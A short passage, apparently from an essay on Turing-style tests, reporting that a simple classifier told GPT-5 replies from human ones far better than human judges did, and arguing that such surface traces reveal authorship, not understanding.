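An equivalence test based on verdicts still depends on the judges. Zhao and colleagues distinguish replies that contain no trace of their source from replies whose traces the judges overlook. They trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and it separated GPT-5's replies from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. Human judges who had to pick the human reply from the same texts had a sensitivity of only 0.27, where zero is guessing. With slightly weaker judges, the replies might have passed for equivalent while still differing in ways that simple software could detect. Those differences show who wrote a reply, but they are very weak evidence of whether the writer understood the story.
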